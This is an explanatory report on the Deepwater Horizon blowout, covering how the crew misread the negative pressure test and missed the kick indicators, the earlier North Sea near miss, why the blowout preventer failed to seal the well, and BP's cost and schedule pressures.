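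Kaluza's e-mail also undermined the test result he was defending. If the bladder effect was pushing 1,400 to 1,500 psi into the well, he reasoned, then the test had lowered the pressure by only 850 to 950 psi, and the full 2,350 psi reduction came only when the crew emptied the riser. By that reasoning, the test had never exposed the cement to the conditions it would face next, so the crew had no basis for calling it a pass.

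A colleague forwarded the e-mail to Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling and completions in the Gulf of Mexico. O'Bryan's reply contained only a greeting, several rows of question marks and a sign-off.

O'Bryan and David Sims, another BP manager and engineer, were on the Deepwater Horizon for a management visit during the test, but the well site leaders did not ask either of them for an opinion. A group of visiting executives walked through the crowded drill shack while the crew was trying to understand the first readings. One of them, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the drillers were confused and asked Harrell and the senior toolpusher, Randy Ezell, to stay and help. Ezell later said that he left before the pressure reached 1,400 psi.

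### No pass mark and no call to shore

The men in the drill shack had no written standard to compare the readings with. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for negative pressure tests, federal rules did not require one, and the industry had not developed one. An independent expert told the Chief Counsel's team that he had to find a description in a textbook.

BP kept revising its plans for sealing the well, but the revisions did not explain how to interpret the pressure test. BSEE's *Appendix G*, a collection of documents from the offshore regulator that eventually took over from the MMS, reproduces six versions of BP's plans and instructions from 12 to 20 April, two of them sent on the day of the test. The 12 April draft left out the test, and Ronnie Sepulvado, a well site leader, had to tell the draft's author, the engineer Brian Morel, to add it. Later versions said when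 to run the test but not what pressures or volumes to expect, what counted as a pass or what to do after a failure. The most detailed instructions came from M-I SWACO's mud engineer, but he was mainly specifying how much fluid to pump and wrote only "conduct negative test" about the test itself.

Kaluza was poorly placed to fill in the rest. He was standing in for Sepulvado, who had gone ashore for a well-control course, and he had not served as a well site leader on this rig before. When he briefed the crew, he left out the test and Harrell had to remind him. Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer, spoke to him by telephone that afternoon and thought Kaluza "wasn't really clear" on the procedure, but neither man pursued the matter. Kaluza spent much of the preparation in his office, working on the next cement plug, and so missed several of the early warnings. He, Vidrine and Morel all described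 a pass as the absence of flow, and the kill line met that definition, which leaves out pressure.

Transocean has argued that its drillers were tradesmen and should not have been expected to interpret such complicated results. The Chief Counsel's team was not persuaded, because a negative pressure test deliberately makes a well underbalanced to see whether it kicks, and Transocean expected its drillers to recognize a kick.

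BP also did not require the well site leaders to report the test result to shore before going on. Guide, the wells team leader in Houston, said afterwards that he would have expected a call about such readings. The rig had called the day before about the float valves. Guide, Sims and two other members of the team said they would have rejected the bladder effect as an explanation and insisted on more testing. These statements are self-serving, but the Chief Counsel's team believed them because nobody who had testified or spoken to it could make sense of the theory either.

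Vidrine mentioned the test to Hafle by phone shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour after the group had accepted the result. He said there had been problems but the crew had resolved them. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen in Houston. He may even have heard about the 1,400 psi reading, but there is no sign that he questioned it.

Industry practice gives the well site leader the final decision on a test. In a court filing, the US Department of Justice (2012) titled its discussion of the test "The Epitome of Gross Negligence". The Chief Counsel's team, which did not assess legal fault, concluded that the Transocean crew and BP's well site leaders had decided as a group. The crew argued that the well had passed, and the leaders gave way after a long discussion. Vidrine said the crew found the length of the discussion funny.

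It is harder to establish why experienced men wanted to agree on a pass. In *Everything was fine*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015) sorted the investigators' accounts of the test using a model of how drillers keep track of a well, which they had built from interviews and from watching crews in a simulator. In their reading, the men expected a pass. The positive pressure test had gone well that morning, and nobody had discussed what to do if the negative one failed. Some of the crew were near the end of their stay offshore and probably tired, the project was six weeks late, and Anderson was about to leave for a promotion. The shift was changing and visitors were crowding the drill shack.

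All of this is plausible, but the study cannot show which factors mattered. Roberts and colleagues had to rely on survivors' accounts to infer what the men who died had been thinking. They were also trying out their own model on the accident, and required only that its categories appear in the accounts.

### The signs that the crew could have seen

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began replacing the rest of the mud in the riser with seawater. The preventer was open again, so from then on the well's safety depended on someone noticing a kick.

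A crew can detect oil or gas entering the well in several ways. If more fluid returns to the rig's storage tanks than the pumps have sent down, the extra has come out of the rock. The flow out of the well should match the flow in, and it should stop soon after the pumps do. More gas in the returning mud is another warning. Drill pipe pressure is harder to interpret. While seawater replaces heavier mud around the pipe, the pressure should fall steadily. If it rises instead, heavy fluid may be coming up from deeper in the well with oil and gas behind it.

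Revette and an assistant driller, Stephen Curtis, were responsible for watching these signs. Joseph Keith, the Sperry mudlogger, provided a second check from a cabin one flight of stairs away. The rig also sent the Sperry data to BP in Houston, to BP's partners Anadarko and MOEX, and to Sperry's offices, but none of them was using it to look for kicks.

The instruments gave the crew limited help. The driller had to set alarm thresholds by hand and could switch the alarms off. Drillers typically set no alarms for flow because the pumps stopped and started too often. When the crew was pumping from one place and returning fluid to another, the computers did not do the subtraction that would have shown a gain in volume. The tank sensors were so unreliable that crews sometimes measured the level with a nut on a string.

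### How routine work hid the flow

The crew was pumping water straight from the sea and sending the returning mud to the tanks, so the volume in the tanks rose whether or not the well was leaking. To detect a leak, someone had to multiply the number of pump strokes by the volume per stroke and compare the result with the volume returned. Drilling crews on this rig regularly did this calculation, but investigators found no evidence that anyone did it that evening.

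Other jobs made the comparison harder. From 8:28 the crew emptied a small tank, the trip tank, into the returning flow. At 8:34 they switched the returning mud to a different tank, drained the sand traps into the tanks the mud had been filling, and started to refill the trip tank. Nobody told Keith about the switch. He noticed the main tanks gaining slowly and called the mud engineer, who correctly told him that the mud was coming from the sand traps. The cranes were also working, which made the rig sway and the flow readings jump.

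Some of this work had to happen then, but according to the Chief Counsel's team, the crew could have waited to use the cranes and clean the tanks. They could also have passed the seawater through a tank on its way down, which would have kept the volumes easy to compare. Keith said after the accident that he had worried about so many jobs running at once, but he had not told anyone. That morning another mudlogger, Cathleenia Willis, had told an assistant driller that pumping mud to a supply boat would limit her view of the tanks. The assistant driller said he would look into it but never got back to her.

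By about 8:50 p.m. the fluid in the well no longer exerted enough pressure to balance the reservoir. BP's model puts the time at 8:52, while Transocean first estimated 8:50 and then gave a range of 8:38 to 8:52 in its 2011 report. At 8:52, Vidrine and Hafle were discussing by phone how to test the next cement plug.

### From 9:01 to the first response

The data showed no clear sign of a kick before about 9 p.m. At 8:59 the crew slowed the pumps, which should have reduced the flow out of the well, but they were emptying the trip tank again, and the flow reading rose. Keith had just stepped out for about ten minutes after telling Curtis.

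At 9:01 the drill pipe pressure, which had been falling for at least 40 minutes, began to rise. Over the next seven minutes it rose about 100 psi while the pumping rate stayed steady. When Keith returned, he reviewed the record and saw nothing wrong.

At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for a sheen test, which checks that the returning fluid carries no oil before the crew dumps it in the sea. Fluid kept coming out of the well for about a minute after it should have stopped. Keith looked at the camera on the flow line and reported no flow. He may have mistaken the flow for the usual dribble after a shutdown, or the crew may already have redirected it away from the camera. While the pumps were off, the drill pipe pressure rose by another 250 psi. The driller may have checked the pressure for a minute and then turned to lining up the next pump.

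By 9:10 the crew was sending the returning fluid overboard, so it bypassed the tanks, the gas sensors, the camera and Sperry's flow meter. Transocean's flow meter was upstream of the fork and should still have registered the flow, but its records were lost when the rig sank. At 9:17 a relief valve blew on one of the pumps, probably because someone had started the pump against a closed valve, and Revette sent a group of men to repair it. Ezell called at 9:20 to ask how things were going, and Anderson said it was going fine.

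These early signs are much easier to see in hindsight. On the rig, a rise of 100 psi appeared as a slight bend in a line on a crowded screen, though the numbers beside it would have shown the rise more clearly. Whenever BP has presented the data, it has turned the Sperry chart on its side and enlarged it so that people can follow it.

The crew's response at 9:30 is harder to excuse. They had noticed that the kill line was at about 800 psi and the drill pipe at about 2,500 psi, and they stopped the pumps to find out why. With the pumps off, the drill pipe pressure rose by 550 psi in about five minutes. Revette had a floorhand bleed it off, but when the valve closed, the pressure quickly rose by another 600 psi. Anderson and Revette looked at the screens and discussed the difference. A witness described them as concerned but calm, and Anderson told him that it would take a little longer to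 work out. He then left for the pump room.

The obvious response was a flow check, which means looking for fluid coming out of the well while the pumps are off. The crew apparently did not do one, and did not call Keith, Vidrine or Ezell. Transocean's investigator later called the pressures "a confusing signal" that took months of work to explain. But the crew did not need a full explanation to check for flow or close the blowout preventer. The Chief Counsel's team calculated that at 9:30 the oil and gas had not yet reached the riser, and that the crew had 10 to 13 minutes before mud appeared on the rig floor.

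Mud overflowed onto the floor between 9:40 and 9:43 and shot to the top of the derrick. Anderson, back in the drill shack, closed an annular preventer at about 9:41, according to the data, but gas was already above it. The crew also had to choose whether to send what was coming up the riser over the side or into the mud gas separator, a tank that saves the mud and vents the gas above the rig. The separator is suited to small amounts of gas. The valves were apparently already set for it, perhaps to avoid spilling oil-based mud into the sea, and the crew left them that way. The mud stopped for a moment, and a crane operator thought they had the well under control. Then the separator overflowed, and gas spread across the rig with almost no wind to carry it off. The first explosion followed at 9:49.

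Revette, Curtis, Keith and another assistant driller, Donald Clark, had dealt with a kick in this well six weeks earlier, on 8 March. They took about half an hour to recognize it, but then they stopped the pumps, checked for flow and closed the well. They were drilling that day, and crews expect kicks during drilling. A 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf found only one that occurred while a well was being abandoned. On 20 April the crew was abandoning the well and believed it had just passed its test. The Chief Counsel's team suspected that the crew no longer considered a kick a realistic danger.

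### The near miss in the North Sea

Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew trusted a tested barrier and nearly lost their rig. On 23 December 2009, the Sedco 711 was preparing a well for production in Shell's Bardolino field in the central North Sea. A valve deep in the well held back the reservoir. According to OE Digital's *Sedco 711*, the valve had passed a pressure test from above and then an inflow test, another name for a negative pressure test.

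The crew then began to replace the mud with seawater, which left the well underbalanced, and the valve failed. As on the Deepwater Horizon, the way they had arranged the pumping made it hard to compare volumes, and they attributed the early signs of a kick to other work on the rig. Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast*, which draws on Transocean documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, reports that a loud noise startled the workers, who saw dark fluid spurting from the well and over the deck. Gas began to surround the rig, and some of the crew ran for the lifeboats.

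The drillers stopped the pumps, then closed an annular preventer and a set of pipe rams, which brought the well under control. Nobody was hurt. About three barrels of mud, nearly a tonne, went into the sea. The incident caused Transocean 11.2 days of extra work and cost it more than £5 million. Mud had already come over the rig floor by the time the drillers acted, so they too had noticed the kick late, but their blowout preventer stopped the flow before the gas could ignite.

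Transocean drew the right lesson, warning in a presentation prepared for a March 2010 conference call that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew's sense of risk. In an advisory of 5 April, it told crews to work out beforehand how much they would pump, how fast, where each fluid would be, what pressures would result and, above all, when the well would become underbalanced. It also told them not to relax "because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested". It issued a fuller advisory on 14 April, six days before the blowout.

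Very little of this reached crews outside the North Sea. Only toolpushers working there joined the March call, and the 14 April advisory went only to the North Sea fleet. Transocean told a British parliamentary committee that it had issued the 5 April advisory to all its rigs, according to OE Digital. The Chief Counsel's team found that Transocean had posted the 5 April advisory on an electronic system the Deepwater Horizon's crew could open, but had never told them it was there. Transocean had also presented the advisory's instructions as a change to the rules for completing wells, the stage that follows drilling and abandonment. There is no evidence that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon read either advisory. Outsiders could not have passed the warning on, because the incident did not become public until August 2010.

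Transocean later argued that the North Sea near miss was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened at a different stage of work and the barrier that failed was a valve rather than cement. It also argued that the advisory merely restated good practice that its crews already knew. These arguments are hard to reconcile with the events of 20 April, when the crew followed none of the five steps. The National Commission dismissed the differences as "largely cosmetic" and thought events might have gone very differently if the crew had known about the near miss and trained on its lessons.

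Training might well have helped, but it is less clear that a memo would have, because the team at Macondo had already received a warning about its own well. After the kick of 8 March, BP sent its Gulf drilling staff a note urging them to speak up as soon as any indicator changed, "no matter how subtle", and Guide told his well site leaders to "up their game". He intended the extra attention to last until the rig left Macondo, but later conceded that it had lasted only until the negative pressure test.

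## Why did the blowout preventer not close off the well?

By the time mud reached the rig floor, the Macondo well was flowing at tens of barrels a minute and gas had risen past the blowout preventer into the riser. The crew first closed a seal that leaked, but steel rams probably stopped the flow about four minutes later. Two minutes after that, the gas in the riser exploded. The blind shear ram should then have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well permanently, but it closed on a bent pipe and cut only partway through. Investigators disagree about what bent the pipe and whether the ram closed that night or on 22 April.

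### How the preventer was built

Cameron, an equipment manufacturer, built the blowout preventer, and the Deepwater Horizon had used it since entering service in 2001. Its two annular preventers sat in a top section that could detach from the rest along with the riser. Crews usually try an annular first because its rubber ring can seal around almost anything in the well, or close off the well when nothing is in it.

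The five sets of rams below were pairs of steel blocks that slid in from opposite sides. Crews could not rely on the blind shear ram to cut a tool joint, the thick threaded end where one length of pipe screws into the next. The casing shear ram could cut thicker pipe and casing but could not seal. The other three sets were pipe rams, which close around pipe between 3½ and 6⅝ inches wide. The lowest set was upside down to hold pressure from above. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this saved time in routine pressure tests but made that set useless against a blowout.

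Annular preventers and pipe rams seal only the space around the drill pipe. Oil and gas can still rise inside the pipe, so equipment at the top of the pipe, on the rig, has to hold them back. With pipe in the well, only the blind shear ram could close off both routes at the seabed. There were several ways to trigger it.

| Trigger | What it should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on the rig | Close whichever annular or ram the crew chooses | The crew closed an annular preventer and then pipe rams before the explosion |
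| Emergency disconnect, also a button on the rig | Close the blind shear ram, then release the riser so that the rig can leave | A crew member pressed it by about 9:56 p.m., with no effect |
| Deadman system | Close the blind shear ram automatically when the rig's power, signals and hydraulic supply all fail | Probably closed the ram partway soon after the explosion, though investigators dispute this |
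| Autoshear | Close the blind shear ram automatically if the top section comes loose | An underwater robot set it off at about 7:30 a.m. on 22 April |
| Underwater robot | Pump fluid straight into the preventer to close a ram | Robots could not raise the pressure on 22 April. They managed it on 26 April, but the well kept flowing |

### The minutes before the explosion

The crew closed the upper annular preventer at about 9:43 p.m. according to the Chemical Safety Board, or 9:41 according to the National Commission's Chief Counsel. A tight seal would have raised the drill pipe pressure above 5,000 psi, but the pressure fluctuated between 400 and 1,800 psi.

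The Board hired consultants from Engineering Services to model the flow. According to their *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), about 35 barrels a minute were passing through the annular preventer as it closed, and 20 to 25 still got through afterwards. When crews close preventers on flowing wells, the flow is usually less than 10 barrels a minute, in the consultants' experience. The consultants think the fast-moving fluid wore away the rubber before it could seal. A later examination found no damage to the closing mechanism, which makes erosion more likely.

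At about 9:47 the crew closed at least one set of pipe rams. The pressure at the rig end of the drill pipe jumped from 1,200 to 5,730 psi, according to *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), Det Norske Veritas' report on the recovered preventer for the federal Joint Investigation Team. A jump that large is strong evidence that the rams had sealed. Pipe rams rely on rubber, as an annular does, and the flow was about as fast as before. But the rams close more quickly, which Engineering Services suggests gave the fluid less time to erode the seal.

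Closing the well at the seabed could not stop the gas already in the riser. Engineering Services estimates that oil and gas filled 10% to 20% of the riser by then, and possibly much more. As the gas expanded, it pushed mud and water out of the top of the riser, which left less weight on the gas and let it expand faster. For seven or eight minutes, gas probably escaped at 100 million to 400 million cubic feet a day, or roughly 70,000 to 280,000 cubic feet a minute. The riser would have run out of gas within 10 to 20 minutes, but the first explosion came at 9:49.

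The preventer also had two pressure sensors that the driller could read from his control panel. Gas entering the riser would have lowered their readings. The sensors disagreed by about 700 psi, but they could detect a change as small as 10 psi. The crew had used them while dealing with the kick in March, but Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone looked at them on 20 April. The sensors had no alarm. Engineering Services estimates that one could have alerted the driller about ten minutes before mud crossed the rig floor, when there was little gas in the riser, and that he would probably have closed the well in time. That may be too hopeful, because the crew had been puzzling over other abnormal pressures since 9:30 without closing the well.

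### Two faulty control pods

The first explosion probably cut the cables between the rig and the preventer, which would explain why the emergency disconnect did nothing. The same damage should have set off the deadman system.

Two control pods on the preventer, one blue and one yellow, ran the deadman. Each pod contained two computers, A and B, that checked for three conditions: no power or signals from the rig, no contact with the other pod, and no hydraulic pressure from the rig. If all three conditions were met, the computers would open a valve that let stored hydraulic fluid drive the blind shear ram shut. Any one of the four computers should have been able to do this alone. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and a 27-volt battery in each pod powered the valves.

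In the blue pod, technicians later found wires that were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. The Chemical Safety Board believes the bad wiring made the pod falsely register a loss of power and signals. The pod therefore began checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure as well, and ran on its 27-volt battery until it was flat. The Board thinks the battery went flat before 20 April, so the pod could not open any valves that night. Transocean's investigators argued that the battery ran down later, after the pod had worked, but the Board rejected this.

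In the yellow pod, the valve that controlled the ram was faulty. It opened when a current in a coil of wire created a magnetic field that lifted a plunger. The valve had two coils, one for each computer, and either could lift the plunger on its own. But the coils were wired to oppose each other, so when both computers sent a current, the magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

The yellow pod should therefore have failed if everything else in it was working. The Board concluded that it probably succeeded because computer B's 9-volt battery was too weak. Only computer A sent a current, so nothing opposed its coil and the valve opened.

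The evidence for this is indirect. When technicians first tested the yellow pod, in May 2010, the valve did not open. Det Norske Veritas ran the deadman sequence on the recovered preventer between November 2010 and March 2011 and called its results for the valve inconsistent. The Board reports that the ram closed in all three runs, though in the first run it closed only after a delay.

A second round of tests, ordered by a federal court, explained this. The tests showed that computer B's battery failed under a realistic load and that the earlier test equipment was faulty. It had powered both coils when the testers meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. The Board then wired a similar valve in the same wrong way and found that it stayed shut with both coils powered but opened when one lost power.

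These tests show how the valve could have opened, but they do not prove that the battery was too weak on 20 April. The battery apparently lasted into the first run in the laboratory, at about 21°C. The Board argues that it would have been weaker near the seabed, where the water is about 2°C. Heat from the electronics kept it warmer than the water, perhaps at 16°C according to court testimony, but the Board calculated that even this was cold enough to matter. If the Board is right, the deadman worked because the weak battery happened to cancel out another fault.

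### Why nobody had found the faults

Existing tests would have exposed both faults. Cameron's factory procedure checks the four computers one at a time. For each, the technician cuts the power and signals, waits 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happens, and then cuts the hydraulic pressure, which should set off the deadman. The technician then repeats the test in the opposite order. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the blue pod would have gone off too early during this procedure.

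Cameron and Transocean also had instructions for testing a rebuilt valve, which called for powering each coil separately and then both together. The yellow pod's valve would have failed only the check with both coils powered. Internal Transocean e-mails suggest that workers had rebuilt the valve on the rig, but the company could find no record of a test.

A test of the whole deadman system could easily have missed both faults. The ram closes if any one of the four computers succeeds, so the crew would have seen the same result with one working computer as with four. Before the blue pod's battery ran down, the system could have passed the test despite the bad wiring in both pods.

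The maintenance records were also confused. A June 2009 report recorded a factory test and a deadman test of the blue pod. But Kenney, Levett and Thompson (2011), in an addendum also called *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer*, noted that the identification numbers in that report matched the electronics later found in the yellow pod. They could not establish when the blue pod's electronics had last had a factory test.

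Federal rules did not require a rig like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman system, and neither the rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test one. Crews had to test the blind shear ram regularly, but they could use a low-pressure function meant for closing the ram when no pipe was in the way. The deadman depended on a high-pressure function, which used a different valve and which nobody had to test. Repeated high-pressure closures can wear out the ram, so there is reason to test sparingly, but even an occasional high-pressure test from each pod would have used the faulty valve.

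The regulator, the MMS, knew that deadman systems could fail undetected. A 2003 study it had commissioned found no way to check whether such a system was still working. If a battery or sensor failed, the first sign would be "failure to operate when needed".

Transocean had identified a similar risk in its own hazard assessment, also from 2003, which called the preventer critical and listed component failure among the hazards. In the weeks before the blowout, the company paid outsiders to assess the rig's condition. They recommended painting, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the annular preventers. The Board did not consider this assessment a substitute for continuous checks on the equipment meant to prevent a major accident.

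### What bent the drill pipe

The blind shear ram could not have sealed the well around the bent pipe even with a perfect control system. Laser scans showed that the pipe had been about 1.2 inches from the preventer's wall, partly outside the reach of the ram's blades. The ram cut some of the pipe and trapped the rest between the flat faces of its two blocks, and the trapped pipe held the blocks apart.

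In a computer model by Engineering Services, the ram sealed at a hydraulic pressure of about 2,700 psi when the pipe was in the centre. When the pipe was against the wall, the ram had not sealed even at 5,480 psi, well above the 4,000 psi that the hydraulic system could supply. Det Norske Veritas ran its own model and also concluded that the ram could not have closed fully. Cameron had never tested the ram on a pipe held against the wall, and industry standards did not mention the possibility.

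Det Norske Veritas thought that the flow of oil and gas had bent the pipe by pushing it upward until a tool joint jammed against the closed upper annular. The flow kept pushing from below, so the section of pipe between the annular and the pipe rams bowed sideways. The company believed this probably happened as soon as the well began to flow. If so, the pipe was out of place before any emergency system could act.

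The Chemical Safety Board attributes the bend mainly to pressure inside the pipe. No pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve is a little longer than the wall on the inside, so the pressure in the pipe pushes against more steel on that side and increases the curve. If the pressure inside is far higher than the pressure outside, the pipe can buckle even while something is pulling on its ends. Engineers account for this by calculating the "effective compression":

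effective compression = compression along the pipe + (inside pressure × inside area) − (outside pressure × outside area)

The effective compression on the drill pipe is the pressure inside times the area of the bore, minus the pressure outside times the area of the circle formed by the outer wall, minus any tension along the pipe. Once the pipe rams had sealed the well, pressure built up inside the drill pipe, while above the rams only the fluid in the riser pressed on it from outside. Engineering Services estimates that by 9:49 p.m. the pressure was 7,940 psi inside and 1,200 psi outside. The pipe was 5.5 inches wide with a 4.78-inch bore, which gives areas of 23.76 and 17.95 square inches, so the pressure contributed 7,940 × 17.95 − 1,200 × 23.76, or about 114,000 pounds. Subtracting 12,500 pounds of tension leaves a little over 101,000 pounds. The consultants calculated that 75,000 pounds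 was enough to buckle the pipe.

On this account, the crew disabled the blind shear ram by successfully closing the pipe rams. When the blind shear ram then closed partway, it punctured the drill pipe and reopened the well that the pipe rams had shut. The pipe rams could not have kept the well shut for long on their own, however. Engineering Services believes that within half an hour the fire had probably damaged the equipment at the upper end of the drill pipe, which would have let oil and gas escape through the pipe.

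Even a crew that reacted in time could end up with a buckled pipe across the blind shear ram. BP's and Transocean's manuals both recommended closing an annular preventer first and then switching to a pipe ram. The Board warned that this sequence could cause the problem without the crew knowing.

### How strong the two explanations are

The pressure explanation depends on which pipe rams the crew closed. Engineering Services thinks they closed only the middle set. If they had also closed the upper set, the free stretch of pipe would have been shorter and stiffer, and buckling it would have taken about 110,000 pounds, more than the estimated load of just under 105,000 pounds at the time of the explosion.

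Investigators found the upper rams closed and locked. Det Norske Veritas knew of no robot that could have closed them later, and concluded that they were already closed by 9:56 p.m. Engineering Services replied that the shape of the pipe was evidence against this. In its model, the pipe moved 3.2 to 3.5 inches off centre at the blind shear ram with the upper and middle rams closed, and 5 inches with only the middle rams closed, which is closer to the measured 5.5 inches. Engineering Services suggested that the surrounding seawater pushed the upper rams inward after the preventer lost power, and that they closed fully once the blind shear ram had cut the pipe.

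Kenney and colleagues, who worked for Det Norske Veritas, had ruled out internal pressure because the walls of the pipe were uniformly thick. But their reasoning applies to a pipe that distorts because one wall is thinner than the other. The Board's mechanism needs only a slight curve, so uniform walls are not evidence against it. Their addendum also called Det Norske Veritas's own account "the most likely scenario", where the original report had stated it as fact. Transocean's contractor, Stress Engineering Services, had proposed effective compression before the Board did, but Transocean did not use the idea in its main report.

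Engineering Services also argues that the force of the flow alone could not have buckled the pipe before the rig sank, but its own figures make this less certain. It calculates that a flow of 23 barrels a minute would exert an upward force of 76,700 pounds, slightly more than the 75,000 needed to buckle the pipe if only the middle rams were closed. It concedes that nobody knows how fast the well was flowing after the explosion. Flow therefore remains a plausible explanation for the buckling if the blind shear ram first closed on 22 April. It is a weaker explanation for buckling just after the pipe rams closed on 20 April, because the flow had stopped and the pipe was under tension.

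A third possibility is that the pipe buckled under its own weight after the fire destroyed whatever was holding it up. The pipe rams would have had to grip the pipe tightly enough to support about 178,000 pounds, but field anecdotes suggest they can hold only 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The Board asked BP and Cameron for data that might have settled this, but neither provided any. The Board thought the explanation unlikely but could not exclude it.

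### Did the ram close on 20 or 22 April?

Det Norske Veritas favoured 22 April as the date the blind shear rams closed. At about 7:30 that morning, roughly three hours before the rig sank, an underwater robot cut a plunger on the preventer to trigger the autoshear. Video of the operation suggests that the autoshear worked. The company had also found that the blue pod's battery was too weak and that the yellow pod's valve behaved unpredictably, so it had little reason to think the deadman had worked, but it did not rule out closure on 20 April.

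The Chemical Safety Board considers 20 April more likely. The video is evidence that the autoshear worked, but it does not show that the ram was still open beforehand. The second round of tests, which the company did not have when it wrote its report, offered an explanation for the valve's odd behaviour. The pressure calculations suggest that the pipe had already buckled by the time the deadman would have acted. The Board's case is stronger because it accounts for more of the test results, but it depends on computer B's battery having been too weak that night.

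Whether the deadman worked depends on when the ram closed. If the ram closed on 20 April, the deadman worked despite its faults, but the bent pipe kept the ram from sealing the well. If it closed on 22 April, the deadman failed when the crew needed it, and the well went without its last automatic protection for a day and a half.

The deadman could not have prevented the first explosion, since that explosion should have triggered it. But if the ram had sealed the well that night, it would have cut off the fire's supply of oil and gas and prevented most of the spill.

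### Pipe that the ram might not have cut

The pipe in the preventer on 20 April was 5½ inches wide, and Cameron rated the blind shear ram to cut it. But for nearly all of the Deepwater Horizon's drilling at Macondo, from February to early April, the crew had used stronger, 6⅝-inch pipe. By Cameron's later formula, cutting the lighter version of the 6⅝-inch pipe at the preventer's depth, with mud in the well, required a hydraulic pressure of about 4,400 psi, but the system could supply only 4,000 psi.

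Cameron rated the ram as able to cut the larger pipe when the rig entered service in 2001, but issued a warning about its ratings in 2007. At least one senior supervisor responsible for the rig's subsea equipment knew of the problem, and Transocean had a workaround, which was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then close the blind shear ram above it. The crew could do this by hand or set the emergency disconnect to do it, but the deadman and the autoshear could operate only the blind shear ram.

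The workaround broke Transocean's rule that the blind shear ram must be able to cut the heaviest pipe on the rig and seal the well "in one operation". BP's rules called for a documented risk assessment of any limit on what the ram could cut, but the Chemical Safety Board found no such assessment. Cameron sold stronger blades that would have fitted the preventer and were rated for the larger pipe.

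The risk existed even without a bad cement job. If the riser had broken or come loose during drilling, seawater would have replaced 5,000 feet of mud above the well. Engineering Services calculates that the pressure at the oil sands would have fallen by 1,470 psi, to 450 psi below reservoir pressure. The well would have started to flow, and the automatic systems might have been unable to cut the pipe.

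The preventer had a similar weakness on 20 April. If the upper annular had sealed as the crew intended, the blind shear ram would have had to close against about 8,550 psi of well pressure. According to Engineering Services, the preventer's stored hydraulic fluid would not have provided enough force to cut even a centred 5½-inch pipe. Federal rules did not specify what pressure to plan for, and designers commonly assumed that the annular preventers would be open when the ram closed.

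### How reliable blowout preventers were

During an incident in June 2003, the emergency disconnect closed this same ram on 6⅝-inch pipe, and the ram cut it. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that one success does not show that a device is reliable, especially since nobody recorded how close the ram had come to failing.

Routine testing adds little evidence that a preventer can cut pipe and seal the well, because cutting pipe can damage the blades. Operators rely on the manufacturer's factory tests and ratings. An industry guideline that Norway's regulator cites in its rules requires a preventer to fail less than once in 100 attempts when sealing around drill pipe or closing an open hole. Because evidence is limited, it sets no requirement for cutting pipe and sealing the well. According to the guideline, data might support the same standard only if the ram is the right size for the pipe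 and no tool joint is in the way, but nobody can guarantee where the tool joint will be.

The 1-in-100 standard also covers only what happens after someone presses the button, so it leaves out the chance that the crew will notice the kick too late. The Board thought a preventer would have difficulty meeting even this standard once the crew's role was included.

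## How far did cost and schedule pressure cause the failures?

According to the National Commission's Chief Counsel, the Macondo well had cost BP more than $142 million when it blew out, against an original plan of $96 million, and was at least 38 days late. The District Court put the delay at 54 days and the overspend at $60 million as of 9 April. BP had gone back to its partners three times for more money.

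BP paid Transocean about $533,000 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, the largest single expense in drilling the well. The court estimated that each extra day cost BP about $1 million in total. At that rate, 38 days of delay would account for $38 million of the $46 million overspend, so BP could save money at Macondo mainly by saving time. BP also wanted to move the rig to a well called Nile and then to another called Kaskida, where BP had to start drilling by 16 May or risk losing the lease.

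Hurrying caused some of the delay. The court found that the kick of 8 March happened because BP drilled faster than its geologists could analyse the data, ignored the data it had, or both. One geologist wrote that "drilling like a bat out of hell" in such a well was "perhaps not wise". The rock collapsed around the drill pipe, and the crew had to cut the pipe with explosives and drill around it.

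The cost and schedule pressure was real, but it is harder to show that this pressure weakened the barriers. The people involved mostly deny that it did, and skipping a precaution saves time whatever the reason for skipping it.

### How BP measured and rewarded speed

BP told its engineers to aim for the "technical limit", the time a well would take if everything went perfectly. According to the Chief Counsel's team, the engineers planned each well from a database of the fastest times for every task. During drilling, BP told the crew each day how long each job should take, recorded the actual time, and compared it with the "Best of the Best". It also tracked about 10,000 cost items, from a $15 cargo box to the daily hire of the rig. At about 70 days per 10,000 feet, Macondo was among the slowest 10% of wells, and it was also in the worst 10% for cost and unproductive time.

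Speed also affected pay. Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries above $200,000, depending partly on their performance reviews. Early in 2010 David Sims, then the engineering team leader, listed delivering wells within their target times as the "#1" priority for himself and for John Guide, the wells team leader. In 2009 Guide's supervisor had written that Guide "championed the every dollar counts culture" and had told him to bring his safety performance up to the level of his drilling performance.

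BP's review forms put safety first, and its code of conduct encouraged anyone with a safety concern to stop work. But BP measured safety mainly by counting injuries and safety meetings, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Blowouts are so rare that a team can make bad decisions for years without seeing any consequence. BP and Transocean managers were visiting the rig on 20 April partly to recognise its good performance.

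BP's risk register for Macondo, a list of what might go wrong with the well, similarly covered the effect of each problem on time and cost but not on safety. An engineer who wanted an extra precaution could therefore see how much time and money it would take, but had no comparable estimate of the danger of leaving it out. The Chief Counsel's team found no sign that anyone used the register once drilling began.

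### The reviews stopped when drilling started

BP divided a well project into five stages: Appraise, Select, Define, Execute and Review. The project team chose a site in the first two, planned the well in Define and drilled it in Execute. Specialists from outside the team reviewed the project before Define and again before Execute, but there was no further peer review until the well was finished. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel's team identified as a possible contributor to the blowout came during Execute.

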